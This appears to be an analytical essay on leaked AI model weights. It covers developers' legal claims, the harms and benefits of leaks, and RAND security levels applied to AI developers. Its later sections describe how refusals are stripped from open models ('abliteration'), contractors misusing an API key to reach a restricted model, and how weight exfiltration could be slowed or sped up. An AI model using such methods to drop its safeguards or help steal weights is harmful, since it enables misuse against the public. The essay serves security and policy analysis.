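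The rulings matter more to the company with the leaked model. It also has a copy of anything the model memorised, so it might owe money to songwriters or photographers even if it owes the developer nothing. If the Munich ruling stands, GEMA could pursue the company over lyrics in a model on German servers. If Getty wins its appeal, a British company that downloads such a model could be importing an infringing copy. Using a model on a foreign server would probably avoid that problem, because the weights would never enter the UK (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

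### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law can protect information whether or not it has an author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A 2016 EU directive sets similar conditions. Weights on a developer's own well-guarded servers meet these conditions. xAI named its weights among its trade secrets when it sued Xuechen Li.

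A developer can share a trade secret with customers who promise to protect it and still keep its legal rights, but careless distribution weakens its claim. Arthur Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly" would have made such a claim harder to defend in court. Meta could have cited its application form and licence as evidence that it protected its weights, but a defendant would have asked how carefully it checked applicants.

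Model weights rarely stay secret once many people have shared them by torrent. A useful precedent is a California case about DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs and revealed confidential technology behind their copy protection. By the time a court ordered one man to stop posting the program, it had spread to many websites. In 2004 an appeals court overturned the order because there was little evidence that the information was still secret. It added that information posted online can remain secret if the posting is too obscure or brief for competitors to learn of it. Weights behind a little-known link might therefore remain secret for some time, but LLaMA's weights could hardly have counted as secret after the first few days.

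A leak can also expose only part of a trade secret. Mistral's model leaked only in quantised form, so the original, unquantised weights may still have qualified as a trade secret afterwards.

The person who took the weights remains liable after they stop being secret, because destroying the secrecy is part of the damage. The developer can also sue anyone who acquired or used the weights while they were still secret and who knew, or had reason to know, that they had been improperly obtained. If the company in the example downloaded the model on the first evening, from a thread calling it stolen, it could be held liable, and a court might order it to give up any profits from its head start. It would have a good defence if it found the model a year later on a dozen public websites.

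### Contract

A developer's simplest claim against an applicant or customer is for breach of contract, which does not require the developer to own a copyright or prove that the model was still secret. An approved researcher who posted LLaMA broke Meta's licence, and Mistral's customer may have been liable under its contract for its employee's leak.

The company in the example did not agree to any terms. Henderson and Lemley write that terms of use can bind, at most, people who deal with the developer. A licence file in the torrent does not change this unless the company accepts the licence in some way. If the company had earlier applied to the developer for the model, the developer could hold it to the terms on the application form. The developer could also sue a company that had persuaded a customer's employee to leak the weights, but this company became involved only after the leak.

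Even a person who signed a contract not to copy the weights may have a defence in the United States. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about whether this includes claims under a contract that forbids copying material copyright doesn't protect. Even if the developer wins, a researcher who leaked a model that cost millions of dollars to train is unlikely to be able to pay damages of that size.

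As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms of use. Developers had suspended accounts instead, which works only against users who need an account.

### The EU database right

The EU gives people who invest heavily in a database a separate right to forbid others from extracting a substantial part of its contents. The right lasts 15 years and does not require the database to be creative. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) raised the possibility that this right covers model weights.

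Weights seem a poor fit for the EU's database right, even though training is expensive and a weights file is an orderly collection of numbers, each at a known position. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items, and the EU's highest court has held that each item must keep some informative value when separated from the rest. A single weight, such as 0.137, has no informative value by itself. The court also held in 2004 that only money spent on finding, checking or presenting existing data counts towards protection, not money spent on creating data. A developer could reply that training finds patterns already present in the training data, but the weights themselves did not exist before training. The training data may well be a protected database, but a person who takes only the weights has not taken that data.

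The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, so Mistral could try to claim it, but Meta and NovelAI's owner, as US companies, could not. The claim would probably fail under current case law. If it succeeded, the right would be the most useful one against the company in the example, because it binds everyone, including people who signed nothing and downloaded the file long after the leak.

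### Hacking and economic espionage

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorisation, and it allows some victims to sue. The intruder at NovelAI is an obvious case for the Act, but insiders are harder to pursue because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people do not exceed their authorisation merely by misusing files they are allowed to open. If the employee who leaked Mistral's model had ordinary access to it, as Mensch's account suggests, the Act would probably not apply.

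It also would not usually apply to the company, which downloaded the file from other people's computers with their consent and never accessed the developer's. The company would be in a very different position if it had paid the intruder or helped plan the break-in.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for someone's economic benefit, with up to ten years in prison and a heavier penalty for theft that benefits a foreign government. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding under this law over Google's documents. It also covers people who knowingly receive or possess a stolen secret, so it could apply to a company that bought weights privately from a thief. Once the weights are on a public torrent, a prosecutor has the same difficulty as the developer in showing that they are still secret. A hobbyist who leaks a model for fun is also harder to prosecute, because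 the prosecutor has to prove that the hobbyist intended to benefit someone economically and knew the owner would be harmed.

### Why developers have not tested their rights

Nobody outside the companies knows who leaked the NovelAI and LLaMA weights, and Mistral seems to have preferred keeping its customer to suing. A developer could instead sue a business that uses leaked weights, but it would first have to find one with enough money to justify the expense.

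A developer that sued over leaked weights would risk a ruling that copyright does not cover them. Such a ruling would undermine future takedown notices and the licences that developers attach to the models they publish. Without one, hosts usually remove files on request, so developers get part of the benefit of copyright without having to prove that they own it.

An uploader could file a counter-notice, and the developer would then have to sue or drop the claim. Henderson and Lemley write that Meta eventually gave up on its takedown notices as LLaMA spread and people began to contest them.

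## What the leaks changed, for harm and for benefit

Meta never recovered the leaked copies of LLaMA, but less than five months later it published a better model that almost anyone could download. From then on, people who wanted to misuse a Meta model no longer needed the leaked one. The effect of a leak is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which can be far smaller than the sum of everything people did with the leaked copy. As a rough formula:

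*extra harm* ≈ *T* × [*h*(leak) − *h*(no leak)]

Here *T* is the number of days until people could have downloaded a comparable model openly, and the *h* terms are the average harm per day during that time with the leak and without it. Benefits are calculated the same way.

### How long until a comparable open release

| Leak | Comparable open release | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion, 17 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 5 days |
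| NovelAI, 6 October 2022 | None that is independent of the leak | Unknown |
| LLaMA, 3 March 2023 | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | 137 days |
| SDXL 0.9, about 6 July 2023 | SDXL 1.0, 26 July 2023 | About 20 days |
| miqu, 28 January 2024 | Llama 3 70B, 18 April 2024 | 81 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, about 22 July 2024 | The same model, 23 July 2024 | About 1 day |

The dates are accurate to within a day or so, but some of the intervals are misleading. Twenty days is too long for SDXL 0.9, because Civitai recorded that anyone could get it from Stability AI by 9 July. The leak therefore gave non-business users access about three days early. Businesses had to wait for the version 1.0 licence whether or not they had a leaked copy.

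The 137-day figure for LLaMA could be too high or too low. The US company MosaicML published MPT-7B, which it found about as good as the smallest LLaMA, on 5 May 2023, 63 days after the leak. Many researchers also had a legal way to get LLaMA from the start. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA when it announced Llama 2, though it didn't say how many it had approved. But the leak probably brought Llama 2's commercial licence forward, so without the leak businesses might have waited longer.

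For miqu, 81 days is close to an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* ranks Meta's model fifth of the 50 that Epoch tracked at the time of its release, so Meta's model set a high standard for "comparable". Mistral's own Mixtral had been open since December 2023, so anyone satisfied with it gained nothing from the leak, though The Decoder reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral in early tests.

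The method fails for NovelAI. The company published its oldest full anime model itself, 684 days after the break-in, but it had been selling better ones since at least November 2023, so few people can still have been waiting for the old one. A fairer end point would be the release of the first open anime model of similar quality. But some obvious candidates, such as Anything V3, probably contained NovelAI's weights, so they can't show how long people would have waited without the leak. Someone else could have trained Stable Diffusion on Danbooru's pictures, as NovelAI had, but nobody knows how soon they would have matched NovelAI's results.

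### Hateful chatbots and fraud

The best-known abusive chatbot linked to LLaMA is BasedGPT, which the software engineer Alfredo Ortega ran on Discord in March 2023. VICE's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* reports that users got it to rank ethnicities from worst to best and to defend a racial slur. When asked who won the Second World War, it replied with a string of numbers and dates.

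VICE reported that Ortega had built the bot from the leak, but according to *Runaway LLaMA* he had downloaded the model legitimately. Shawn Presser examined a screenshot and concluded that the bot was probably running LLaMA. His conclusion doesn't settle whether Ortega used the leaked copy, because the leaked files were identical to the ones Meta sent to applicants. The harm was small either way. The Discord server had a little over 350 members, and many of them had come for the offensive answers.

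The leak's role is clearer on 4chan because its anonymous users are less likely to have had Meta's approval to use LLaMA. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, found that customised models and screenshots of conversations with them kept appearing there after Meta asked for the download link to be removed. Some users had adapted LLaMA, but others had made similar chatbots with AI tools that were already public.

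Fraudsters could also choose from many models without relying on a leak. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 uncensored language models by tracing how people had fine-tuned, merged and compressed open-source ones. Some had over a million downloads. The paper cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly use such models to run malicious services.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of modified models and tested 20 of them with unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or advice on committing crimes. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and the modified ones complied far more often. By 2025 a fraudster had little reason to use LLaMA or miqu, because newer open models were better and easier to find. No fraud is publicly known to have depended on a leaked copy of either.

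Much of the evidence for more serious misuse is anecdotal, because developers can't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers. WYSU (2026) reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The claim may be an empty boast, and it doesn't show which model the person used.

### Sexual images of real people and children

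In August 2022, 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion. This is the clearest harm from a leaked copy, because the model's public release was still days away. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article that Mind Matters (2022) excerpted. But the leak brought this abuse forward by less than a week, since people could make the same pictures with official copies after 22 August.

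*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people, 96% of them targeting women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Throughout that period, anyone could legally download Stable Diffusion, one of the two model families the variants were based on. Some variants may descend from NovelAI's leaked models, which were versions of Stable Diffusion, but nobody has measured how many.

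The evidence on images of child abuse also points mainly to open releases. The Internet Watch Foundation's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) examined one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. The foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material online, assessed the 11,108 images most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under UK law, including 2,562 that looked like photographs.

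Offenders overwhelmingly recommended a single open-source tool and complained that hosted services blocked their requests. The Internet Watch Foundation noted that offenders could legally download everything they needed. So the availability of weights mattered a great deal to this abuse, but offenders did not need leaked ones.

Later figures are higher, especially for video. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The leaks can't explain much of that increase, because none of the models known to have leaked was built to generate video. According to the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), AI-generated material is still a small proportion of the abuse imagery its analysts handle.

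Whether a release counts as a leak matters most for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* uses it as an example of a model whose makers meant well but whose training data can contain abuse images, and which offenders can fine-tune to produce more. Runway had a good claim to publish version 1.5, and version 1.4 was already open. If the release had been a leak, as Stability first described it, leaks would account for much more of the harm.

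Stability excluded pornography from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in autumn 2022. A user of a dark-web forum complained that this made abuse images "much harder" to produce. A developer's decisions can therefore reduce abuse, though only among people who move to the new version, because earlier weights remain usable whether they were leaked or published.

### Research and software

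The LLaMA leak mostly helped people whom Meta would have rejected or kept waiting, such as independent researchers and curious programmers. University groups such as Stanford's Alpaca team could get the weights from Meta.

The most lasting benefit was probably software for running models on ordinary computers. llama.cpp appeared a week after the leak, and people later used it for Llama 2, miqu and many other models. Because of the leak, many people could test and improve it. It also lets people run uncensored models where no developer can monitor their use.

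Some safety research also needs the weights. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Their work helped developers by showing how easily someone with the weights could remove a model's refusals, but it also became the basis for "abliteration", a method of removing them. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

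By 2024 researchers had many openly released models to work with and did not need a leaked one. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights can reduce the largest risks from AI by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of what AI can do. A leak serves those purposes less well than an open release. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out in 2023 that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright, but it still concluded that openness is more beneficial overall.

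### What the developers lost

NovelAI had the most to lose, because it had no plan to publish its models. It may have lost sales because of the leak, but it could still afford to develop new models. NovelAI says it trained its latest model, V5, itself, using 268,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips, and that V5 is twice the size of V4.5. Mistral's business customers had a reason to keep paying, since the leaked model, miqu, came without a licence.

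Meta and Stability AI lost control over when their models came out, and most came out a few days or weeks early. Presser told VICE that he expected the LLaMA leak to lead to fewer model releases in the long term. That did not happen at Meta, which published Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 within the next 17 months.

The effect on reputation varied. Meta received the senators' hostile letter, while Mistral probably gained more than it lost, because the leak drew attention to how good its models were.

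### Whether future leaks would do as little harm

Each of the leaked models was weak, old, or soon matched by open models, so these cases don't show that leaks in general do little harm. A leading model leaked in late 2026 would not be weak, and it might not be old or soon matched either.

LLaMA could be made to produce insults, but it was too weak to be much use in a serious attack. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that leading closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are getting good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that such models can already do this to a real company. If one of them leaked, the daily harm could therefore be far greater than it was with LLaMA.

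The age of a leaked model depends on how it leaks. A customer's copy may be several months old, as miqu was. The leading closed developers mostly don't share their weights, so a leak from one of them is more likely to involve an intruder or an employee, who could take the newest model, perhaps before its release.

**Open competition** still offers some protection, because a leak would add only the difference between the leading model and what people can already download. WNYC cites an estimate from Bengio and colleagues that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as rapidly closing the gap. If they were six months behind, *T* would be about 180 days, not much longer than the interval for LLaMA.

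Attackers can already download capable models. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 72% chance of producing at least one working exploit. This calculation is too simple because the model may fail every time on some flaws, but an attacker can keep trying after many failures.

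A six-month lead over open models could still matter much more for hacking than it did for chatbots. Security researchers told WNYC that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may have an advantage over attackers who have only open ones. A leak would remove this advantage before the companies had finished patching. The damage could also outlast the six months, because stolen data would stay exposed even after open models caught up.

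A leading model's size would keep most hobbyists from running it, but would be much less of an obstacle to a government or a well-funded criminal group, which can buy or rent the hardware and could do the most damage. Past leaks are therefore a fair guide to the leak of another ordinary model that its developer is about to publish, but a poor guide to the theft of a leading one.

### The case that wider access helps defenders

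When Meta released Llama 2, it argued that open access is safer because many developers can test a model and fix its problems quickly. The NTIA, a US government agency, adds that people with the weights can use a model without sharing their data with anyone else. Hugging Face did this when it used an open model to investigate the July 2026 attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

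This is a good argument for publishing some models, but a much weaker one for leaks. Hugging Face got the help it needed from a model that anyone could legally download. Among defenders, a leaked leading model would mainly help those who can't get approved access or whose work the developer's filters block. Many of them would hesitate to use a stolen file, and some could not afford to run it. Criminals would be less hesitant. They also need to find only one flaw that works, whereas a defender has to find the flaw, fix it and get customers to install the fix.

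If a leading model leaked, withholding it from defenders would make little sense. The developer could limit the damage by quickly giving many more defenders access to the hosted version and relaxing its restrictions on their security work.

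## What level of protection the leaked copies had

People often cite the leaks as evidence that AI companies guard their models badly. RAND's scale of weight protection provides a way to check how far the leaks support that view.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A developer at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. At SL2 it can also stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once, and at SL3 it can stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is enough to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states, and SL5 might stop even their top-priority operations. RAND also specified each attacker's resources, which range from one person with several days and $1,000 to a thousand people with years and $1 billion. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular,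 a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, the team identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

Even SL5 does not guarantee security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, defines it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the world's most capable attackers.

### Placing the leaks on the scale

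A copy's place on the scale should depend on the least capable person who could have leaked it, because a leaker may be far more skilled than the leak required. An expert hacker who wanted LLaMA, for example, could have filled in Meta's form like everyone else.

| Leaked copy | Least capable person who could have leaked it | Ceiling on that copy's protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, and probably Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 | An approved applicant with a link | Below SL1, if an amateur could get approved |
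| Mistral's miqu | A customer's employee with ordinary access | Below SL3 |
| NovelAI's image models | An intruder of unknown skill | Below SL3, probably lower |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Anyone who found the files, if the exposure was accidental | Below SL1 |

The miqu leak took no hacking skill, since the employee only had to upload a few files. But RAND puts insiders at the same level as criminal syndicates, presumably because they are already past most of the defences. An amateur who didn't work for the customer might have failed to get the files. The leak therefore shows that the customer's copy was below SL3, but not whether it met SL2, SL1 or neither.

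LLaMA's applicants were insiders in the same sense, but becoming one was much easier. An amateur with a convincing story could have applied, and the leak would then have required only SL1's weakest attacker. Meta has never explained how strictly it checked applicants. If it turned away every impostor, LLaMA's ceiling would be the same as miqu's.

NovelAI's level of protection is the hardest to judge, because nobody has established how the intruder got in. An amateur could have used a password left in public code, while exploiting a previously unknown software flaw would have taken more skill. The timing suggests a fairly small effort, because NovelAI had been selling the image models for three days, about as long as RAND assumes an amateur would spend on an attack. However, the intruder could have been inside the company's systems for longer, as NovelAI had been running its writing service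 since 2021. Still, a state or a large criminal group would have had little reason to give anime models away on 4chan.

### Why a leak gives only a ceiling

Suppose that a copy's protection is at level *L*, and that an attacker whom level *A* should stop gets the file. Then

*L* < *A*

A theft puts an upper limit on how well the file could have been protected, but no lower limit. A file stolen by a criminal syndicate may have been at SL2, or on an open server that took little skill to access.

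The maximum is not completely certain either, because the levels describe what a developer can probably stop. If a company at SL1 stops 95% of amateur attempts, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed. Anyone on the internet could try to attack NovelAI, so a single break-in is good evidence of weak protection but doesn't prove it. This doubt matters less for LLaMA and miqu, because nothing stopped the leakers, who already had the files, from sharing them.

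The ceiling also applies only to the copy that leaked. Meta had its own copies of LLaMA, and whoever posted the torrent had no need to attack them. The torrent would have contained the same files whether Meta kept those copies on a heavily guarded server or on an engineer's laptop. A leak through the easiest route therefore gives almost no evidence about how secure the harder ones were.

### From the leaks to "developers' security is poor"

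The argument that the leaks show poor security at AI developers seems simple, but it needs at least five premises:

1. The weights of several models reached people whom the developers had not authorised.
2. Whoever kept the copies that leaked had protected them poorly.
3. The developers themselves kept those copies.
4. They protected their most valuable models no better.
5. Today's leading developers protect their models about as badly.

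The first premise is true, and the second is mostly true. A university that kept LLaMA on a shared server may have been following its usual practice for research files, but that practice could not stop a person who wanted to share them.

The third premise fails for LLaMA and miqu because Meta and Mistral had deliberately given the leaked copies to outside researchers or customers. The leaked copy of Stable Diffusion was probably shared deliberately too. The security of a researcher's computer or a customer's office network reveals very little about the security of the developer's own systems. The premise holds for NovelAI, which had kept the leaked weights to itself.

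The fourth premise is doubtful even where a developer held the copy. Companies usually spend more on protecting things whose loss would hurt them more. Meta was about to publish Llama 3.1 405B, so it had little reason to guard it like a trade secret in the final days. NovelAI is again the exception, because the image models were its newest product and customers were paying for them.

NovelAI is the only remaining case that supports most of the argument, but it does not support the fifth premise. NovelAI was a small company in 2022, so its break-in is a useful warning to other small companies that sell access to a model. It is weak evidence about companies that now spend far more on security and have been expecting spies for years.

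A defender of the argument could reply that choosing who gets a copy is part of security. RAND's framework supports this. Its list of threats, which the report's first author, Sella Nevo, reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, includes both "vendors with access to information" and "organizationally approved access". The senators who wrote to Meta took the same view when they argued that the company should have expected LLaMA to spread.

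Meta and Mistral chose arrangements under which one careless or generous person could release the weights, and in both cases someone did. But that choice doesn't show that either company was unable to protect a model. Meta accepted the risk to support research, and Mistral accepted it to get early customers. Either could have kept its next model entirely on its own servers, and the earlier leak would have been no evidence of how secure that model was.

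### A model is as safe as its least protected copy

A narrower conclusion does survive. If a model exists in *n* copies, protected at levels *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the protection of the model as a whole is

*L*(model) = min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ)

If a developer's own servers are at SL4, two customers keep copies at SL2, and a researcher has a copy on a laptop that does not even reach SL1, then the model as a whole is below SL1. Raising the developer's servers to SL5 would be very expensive and leave the model below SL1. Deleting the copy on the laptop would raise the model to SL2. To get any higher, the developer would have to improve both customers' security or take their copies back.

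The formula is a little too pessimistic in some cases. A thief has to know that a weak copy exists, and Mistral had not published a list of its early customers. The weakest copy may also be a worse version of the model, as miqu probably was, although miqu had most of the original's abilities. How well a copy is protected can depend on the attacker. The person who leaked LLaMA had already got past every barrier around one copy, but may have had no chance of getting into Meta's data centres.

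None of these exceptions helps a developer that secures its main servers but leaves other copies of the weights poorly protected. An attacker who finds one of those copies doesn't need to break into the main servers.

The same reasoning applies inside a single company. A leading developer may have the finished model in several data centres, some owned by cloud companies, plus backups and late checkpoints that are nearly as good. Some copies have been in much less secure places. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that companies sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects them to keep weights only in data centres in future. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has done this or has overlooked an old copy on a test server.

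### The December 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

Much better evidence on the leading developers comes from people who have assessed them. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

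A company "at" SL3 can probably keep out criminal syndicates, as Faisal explains, but a company "just below" it can't be relied on to do so. The claim that the two companies are safe from ordinary criminals therefore holds only if they have fully reached SL3, and Rosen thinks they have not.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious objection, because many of the controls that separate one level from the next are invisible from outside. A reviewer can't tell from published documents or interviews whether two people really have to approve every copy, or whether an alarm goes off when a large file moves. An outsider could rate a company too low by missing such controls, or too high by trusting the company's description of them. Reuters could not independently verify the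 report, and the reviews are not public.

But the objection is mainly relevant to whether Anthropic has reached SL3. There is much less room for dispute about whether it can stop the most capable states, because the company has answered that itself.

### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

Anthropic had addressed the question four months earlier in its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers its models pose. It said its safeguards were not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws into a new attack. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect against such attackers, and that it was investing heavily to be able to. Its admission about itself is strong evidence, since a company has little to gain from exaggerating its own weaknesses. Its statement about competitors is weaker evidence,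 because Anthropic presumably knows their internal systems no better than RAND knows Anthropic's.

The safeguards belong to Anthropic's own AI Safety Level 3 standard, or ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic first applied it to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, partly to protect weights "from being illicitly obtained" (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard is meant to stop attackers such as criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic's safety policy has also included ordinary employees, but not insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state.

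That list is close to RAND's description of SL3, except that it leaves out the most capable insiders. A company that met the ASL-3 standard exactly would therefore be at about SL3 or slightly below it. The reviews reportedly reached the same result, which can be worked out without access to Anthropic's systems. However, Anthropic's policy can show only whom the company is trying to stop, not whether it would succeed against a determined criminal group.

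ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, lists ten controls that Anthropic described. Several of them address the routes that leakers used in the past:

- **Two-person approval.** One employee cannot get access to the weights alone, so a lone enthusiast like the one who leaked miqu would need an accomplice.
- **Limits on outgoing traffic.** A thief who reaches the file still has to move it out. If only 20 gigabytes a day could leave without raising an alarm, a two-terabyte model would take 100 days.
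- **Approved programs only.** The machines refuse to run software that is not on a list, which makes it harder for an intruder to bring in tools.
- **Hardware keys and hourly logins.** A stolen password is not enough by itself, and a hijacked session with special privileges soon expires.

Research published in 2026 found that weights can be compressed enough to shorten a theft considerably, so a limit on outgoing traffic gives defenders less time than the uncompressed file size suggests. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version and did not identify the six. This is reasonable because the caveats would help an attacker, but readers can't tell how much protection any one control provides.

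All ten controls work only on machines that Anthropic controls or can set rules for, and the company expects protecting the weights to become harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some of which have less mature security than others, and this enlarges the problem of the least protected copy. It also expects models' abilities to improve faster than defences, which would help attackers. Finally, as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to people who want a version without safeguards.

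### Break-ins that did not reach the weights

Two incidents in 2026 are easy to misread in the same way as the leaks. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a hosted model. They could use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. This was probably the same incident as the unauthorised use by a group on Discord, although published accounts differ on how the group gained access.

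Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to ai.rud.is, nobody reached the weights. The contractors' platform was below SL3, since insiders with no known state backing got past its controls. But the platform only provided access to the model and did not store the weights, so its weakness did not lower their protection.

In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from a small Indian company, Hacktron, had used Claude to break into OpenAI. Three people are a tiny team by RAND's standards, so the systems they entered were probably not at SL3. As with the leaks, this upper limit on security applies only to the systems the attackers reached, since a developer can protect its weights well even if its website is badly protected.

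The Hacktron break-in is worrying mainly because it suggests that a defence good enough for SL3 in 2024 may now stop fewer attackers, even if the defence hasn't changed. RAND's 2024 scale described attackers by how many people, how much time and how much money they had. A model that finds software flaws does part of those people's work, so three researchers with such a model may be able to do what once took ten.

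### What a higher level would cost

Rosen's proposals for OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce the number of ways to reach the weights. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), she wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can open. She also thinks they need the US government's classified assessments of the threat, which no private company can produce for itself.

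These measures could slow the development of new models, because researchers use the weights constantly to train and test them. A company that makes every use slower may fall behind one that doesn't. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, therefore has a good case when she says the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down first, at least among companies in the same country.

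## What the public record can and cannot show

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. This is weaker evidence that developers guard their models well than it seems, because the people most able to steal a leading model would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the developer might too.

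The context suggests that Bengio and colleagues meant leading developers, which NovelAI was not, so the break-in there may only appear to contradict their statement. The statement comes from a box about closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the next sentence mentions "other security breaches at leading AI companies".

A narrow definition of theft is a less convincing explanation. Bengio and colleagues treat theft and leakage separately, which would exclude LLaMA and miqu but not a break-in like the one at NovelAI. They could have required confirmation from a court or an outside investigator, but that would exclude most corporate break-ins. They may also have overlooked NovelAI. In any case, the statement is sound only if limited to leading developers.

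### Fireworks AI, October 2026

The closest case to a confirmed weight theft since then is a break-in at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Later that month, intruders attacked a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines and used that access to reach the machines. On 9 November, Fireworks confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

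The public record does not show whose models these were or whether the intruders downloaded them. The files may have been unfinished fine-tuned versions of open models, since at least one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open models. If the intruders copied the files, they stole weights from a host rather than from a leading developer. No leading developer has publicly confirmed that its weights were stolen.

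The intruders may not have been looking for weights at all. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks connected the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to hosted models and resell it. This crime is hard to hide for long because the victim gets the bill. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that the intruders ran their own program on Fireworks' machines on 24 October and that the company detected them that day. A thief who wanted only the weights could have copied them without running up a bill or starting a suspicious program.

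### Why a theft may never become public

If a thief publishes the weights, outsiders can examine the files themselves. If the thief keeps them secret, the developer has to detect the theft, someone has to disclose it, and someone reliable has to confirm it. The chance that a theft becomes public is therefore

*P*(public) = *P*(detected) × *P*(disclosed, if detected) × *P*(confirmed, if disclosed)

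Suppose a hobbyist posts a stolen model on 4chan. Detection is certain, and if disclosure and confirmation each have a 95% chance, the theft has about a 90% chance of becoming public. Now suppose a state steals the model, and the chances are 50% for detection, 30% for disclosure and 70% for confirmation. That theft has only about a 10% chance of becoming public.

With these invented figures, ten thefts by hobbyists and ten by states would produce about nine public cases involving hobbyists and one involving a state. Anyone who counted only public cases would conclude that hobbyists commit 90% of thefts, when they commit half. The six known leaks, from Stable Diffusion to Llama 3.1 405B, are consistent with this selection effect, because in each case someone put the weights online.

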